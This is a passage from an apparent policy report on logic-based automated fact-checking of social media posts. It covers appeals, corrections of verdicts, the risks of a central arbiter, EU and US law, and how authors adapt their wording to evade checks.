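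A logic-based checker makes appeals easier to sort, because an author can say which part of the verdict is wrong:

- The translation: "I meant the number of people out of work, not the rate."
- A premise: "That figure is out of date."
- The context: "I was quoting the claim to criticise it."
- The consequence: "The verdict is right, but reducing my post's reach is excessive."

A person who reads plain English can judge the complaint about translation by comparing the post with the formula's back-translation. The panel that approved the premise should answer the complaint about the figure, but someone else should make the final decision so that the panel doesn't judge its own work. Complaints about the reasoning itself should be rare, and rerunning the proof with a second solver settles them.

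Appeals need to be fast as much as they need to be fair. If a post loses reach during the first day of an election debate, restoring it a week later is little use to its author. A platform could suspend the penalty while it considers an appeal and put a notice on the post saying that its author disputes the verdict. Dishonest authors would then appeal just to delay the penalty, so the platform might withdraw this protection from accounts that repeatedly lose appeals.

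### Correcting a published verdict

If the statistical office revises the unadjusted starting rate from 2.1% to 2.2%, the unemployment claim goes from proved to refuted, and a program can find the verdicts that used the old figure and rerun those checks. A person should approve the new wording, and the correction has to reach every copy that carried the old verdict.

The author did nothing wrong, since the claim matched the figures available at the time. The corrected note should give both results ("True on the figures published in May. The office has since revised them, and the rise is now slightly less than double."), and the platform should not penalise the post for the revision. If a revision instead makes a claim true after it was marked false, the platform should lift any penalty and, where it can, tell the people who saw the old note.

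Kekatos and colleagues report that fact-checking organisations correct verdicts by hand dozens of times a year, and found no formal method for doing it. They suggest starting from belief revision, a branch of logic from the 1980s about how to accept new information that contradicts existing beliefs while giving up as few of those beliefs as possible. The standard theory requires always accepting the new information, which is a bad rule for a fact-checker because the newest item may be a forged press release. Later versions let the system reject information that isn't credible enough, though someone still has to decide how credible is enough.

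Corrections are also hard to share between organisations because ClaimReview, the common format for machine-readable fact-checks, doesn't require a shared identifier for each claim. A program that finds an error in one organisation's verdict therefore can't reliably find the same claim elsewhere or record that two organisations disagree about it.

### The case against a central arbiter

Giving one body the power to decide what is true creates a target for anyone who wants to control debate. In the ethics statement for NL2FOL, their fallacy detector, Lalwani and colleagues warn that governments or organisations could use such software to silence speech under the pretext of promoting rational debate. They also fear that relying on it too much could discourage complex or dissenting arguments. Logic adds a particular danger, because a computer proof sounds final even when the dispute is about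 a definition.

Even a well-meaning arbiter can do harm, because its mistakes affect everyone at once. If it limits the reach of people who disagree with it, it also limits the reach of those who could correct it. Distrust of the arbiter alone can defeat the project. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, justified ending the company's US fact-checking programme by saying that fact-checkers had been "too politically biased". The Reuters Institute's *What fact-checkers in Central and Eastern Europe learnt* advises newsrooms to prepare for politicians to call them censors.

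Supporters of logic-based checking can reply that if an operator publishes its premises, opponents can find the biased ones. But critics can also use what an operator publishes against it. EFCSN's *Transparency should not be weaponised* (October 2026) described a campaign against Faktoje, an Albanian fact-checker that works with Meta. Media outlets used the financial statements that Faktoje publishes voluntarily to cast doubt on its independence. Published premises would give critics similar material, but would also let them make specific complaints that the operator could answer.

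Replayable proofs prevent an operator from secretly changing the reasoning to suit a friend, but not from choosing convenient facts. Someone could test for such choices by running the checker on matched claims about rival politicians and comparing the definitions it applies.

Competition among checkers would limit the power of any one of them. Readers or platforms could choose among several, and a disagreement would show that a verdict depends on contested premises. Competition would help less if every checker used the same language model, because they might all mistranslate the same sentence into logic. Running several checkers would also require funding, at a time when more than three times as many fact-checking projects close as open.

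The best protection against the checker's mistakes is probably to limit its verdicts to adding notes, not removing statements. If a note is wrong, people can still read the statement and defend it, but a mistaken removal hides the evidence of the mistake. Some critics will object that even a note puts official weight behind one side, which is a good reason for the note to show the figures and how the checker read the claim instead of a one-word label.

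### The law in Europe and the United States

The EU's Digital Services Act sets most of the duties a European operator would face. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year the serious risks their services create, including risks to elections, public health and freedom of expression. They must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks and pay for a yearly independent audit. A checker may lower some of these risks by reducing misinformation and raise others by suppressing lawful speech.

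Other duties apply to most platforms above a minimum size. If a platform removes a post or reduces its reach for breaking the law or its own terms, it has to tell the author why, what facts it relied on and whether it used automated tools. The author has at least six months to complain, free of charge, and the platform can't decide the complaint by automated means alone. The author can also go to an independent dispute body, whose decision isn't binding. The Act doesn't make false statements illegal or require platforms to use fact-checking software. As Kekatos and colleagues note, the audit duty falls on the platform, not on the company that supplies the checker.

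Logical records could supply part of the evidence. The formula and its premises show a post's author which facts the platform relied on. Software can also check whether the platform follows its own rules, such as a promise that a person will review every flagged post within 30 minutes during a crisis, and record each failure. Model checking represents the moderation policy as a set of possible steps and searches for a forbidden sequence, such as restoring a post without the required review.

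Such records show that the platform followed a rule. They don't show that the rule reduces any risk to elections, that reviewers had enough training, or that the premises were fair. Guaranteeing each component also doesn't guarantee the published verdict, because errors can enter between components. Kekatos and colleagues cite research that found audits of AI systems inconsistent and often technically shallow. They found no work that directly applies formal methods to legal duties in this field, and suggest starting with a single audit duty written in a form that software can check.

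The United States has no federal counterpart to the Act. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to display and how. A platform may therefore run a checker or drop one, as Meta did, and officials generally can't order it to remove lawful falsehoods. A January 2025 executive order prohibited federal officials from using government resources to restrict protected speech.

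The federal government has also opposed work against misinformation abroad. Jacobson reports that Nina Jankowicz, who briefly led a federal board on disinformation in 2022 until critics accused it of censorship, used her keynote at GlobalFact in June 2026 to criticise the government for denying visas to researchers and lobbying against the Digital Services Act. She also called investigations in Congress punitive. Supporters of these measures see them as a defence of free speech. An operator active in both Europe and the United States has to expect that records it keeps for European auditors could become evidence in an American inquiry into censorship.

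### Authors who adapt

Once a verdict has consequences, some users will change their wording to avoid it. A checker that penalises only provable falsehoods makes vague accusations, leading questions and misleading truths safer to post than plain claims. The post about unemployment might become "Ask yourself why so many people here are out of work." The number of refuted posts would fall, and the operator might wrongly conclude that users had become more honest.

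To find the checker's mistakes, the operator has to sample posts that it passed or couldn't judge, as well as those it flagged. The operator can also test whether rewording a post changes the verdict. Some techniques guarantee that a language classifier's answer will stay the same however words are swapped for synonyms from a fixed list. Kekatos and colleagues warn that these guarantees don't cover genuine material used deceptively, such as an authentic photo from another event, a quotation without its qualifying sentence, or a real statistic applied to the wrong population.

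Publishing the checker's rules makes them easier to evade, but an author who studies the premises to avoid contradicting them mostly ends up making fewer false statements. Knowledge of the translator's mistakes is more dangerous, because authors can use it to get a false statement past the checker unchanged. An operator can publish the premises and proofs while keeping its list of known translation errors private until it has fixed them.

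A propagandist with unlimited access to the checker could have a language model write many versions of a misleading message and keep those that pass. Platforms could slow this down by limiting private checks per account and looking for streams of near-identical drafts, but neither measure would stop someone who runs an open copy of the software. Automated publishing is already common. Mündges reports that European fact-checkers have found hundreds of pages automatically posting fabricated or misleading stories about politicians and celebrities.

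Adrianus Warmenhoven, a cybersecurity adviser who spoke at GlobalFact, said that fakes only need to be "good enough". A checker with as many errors as a fake loses its readers' trust, so its operator has to spend time on review that a propagandist can skip.
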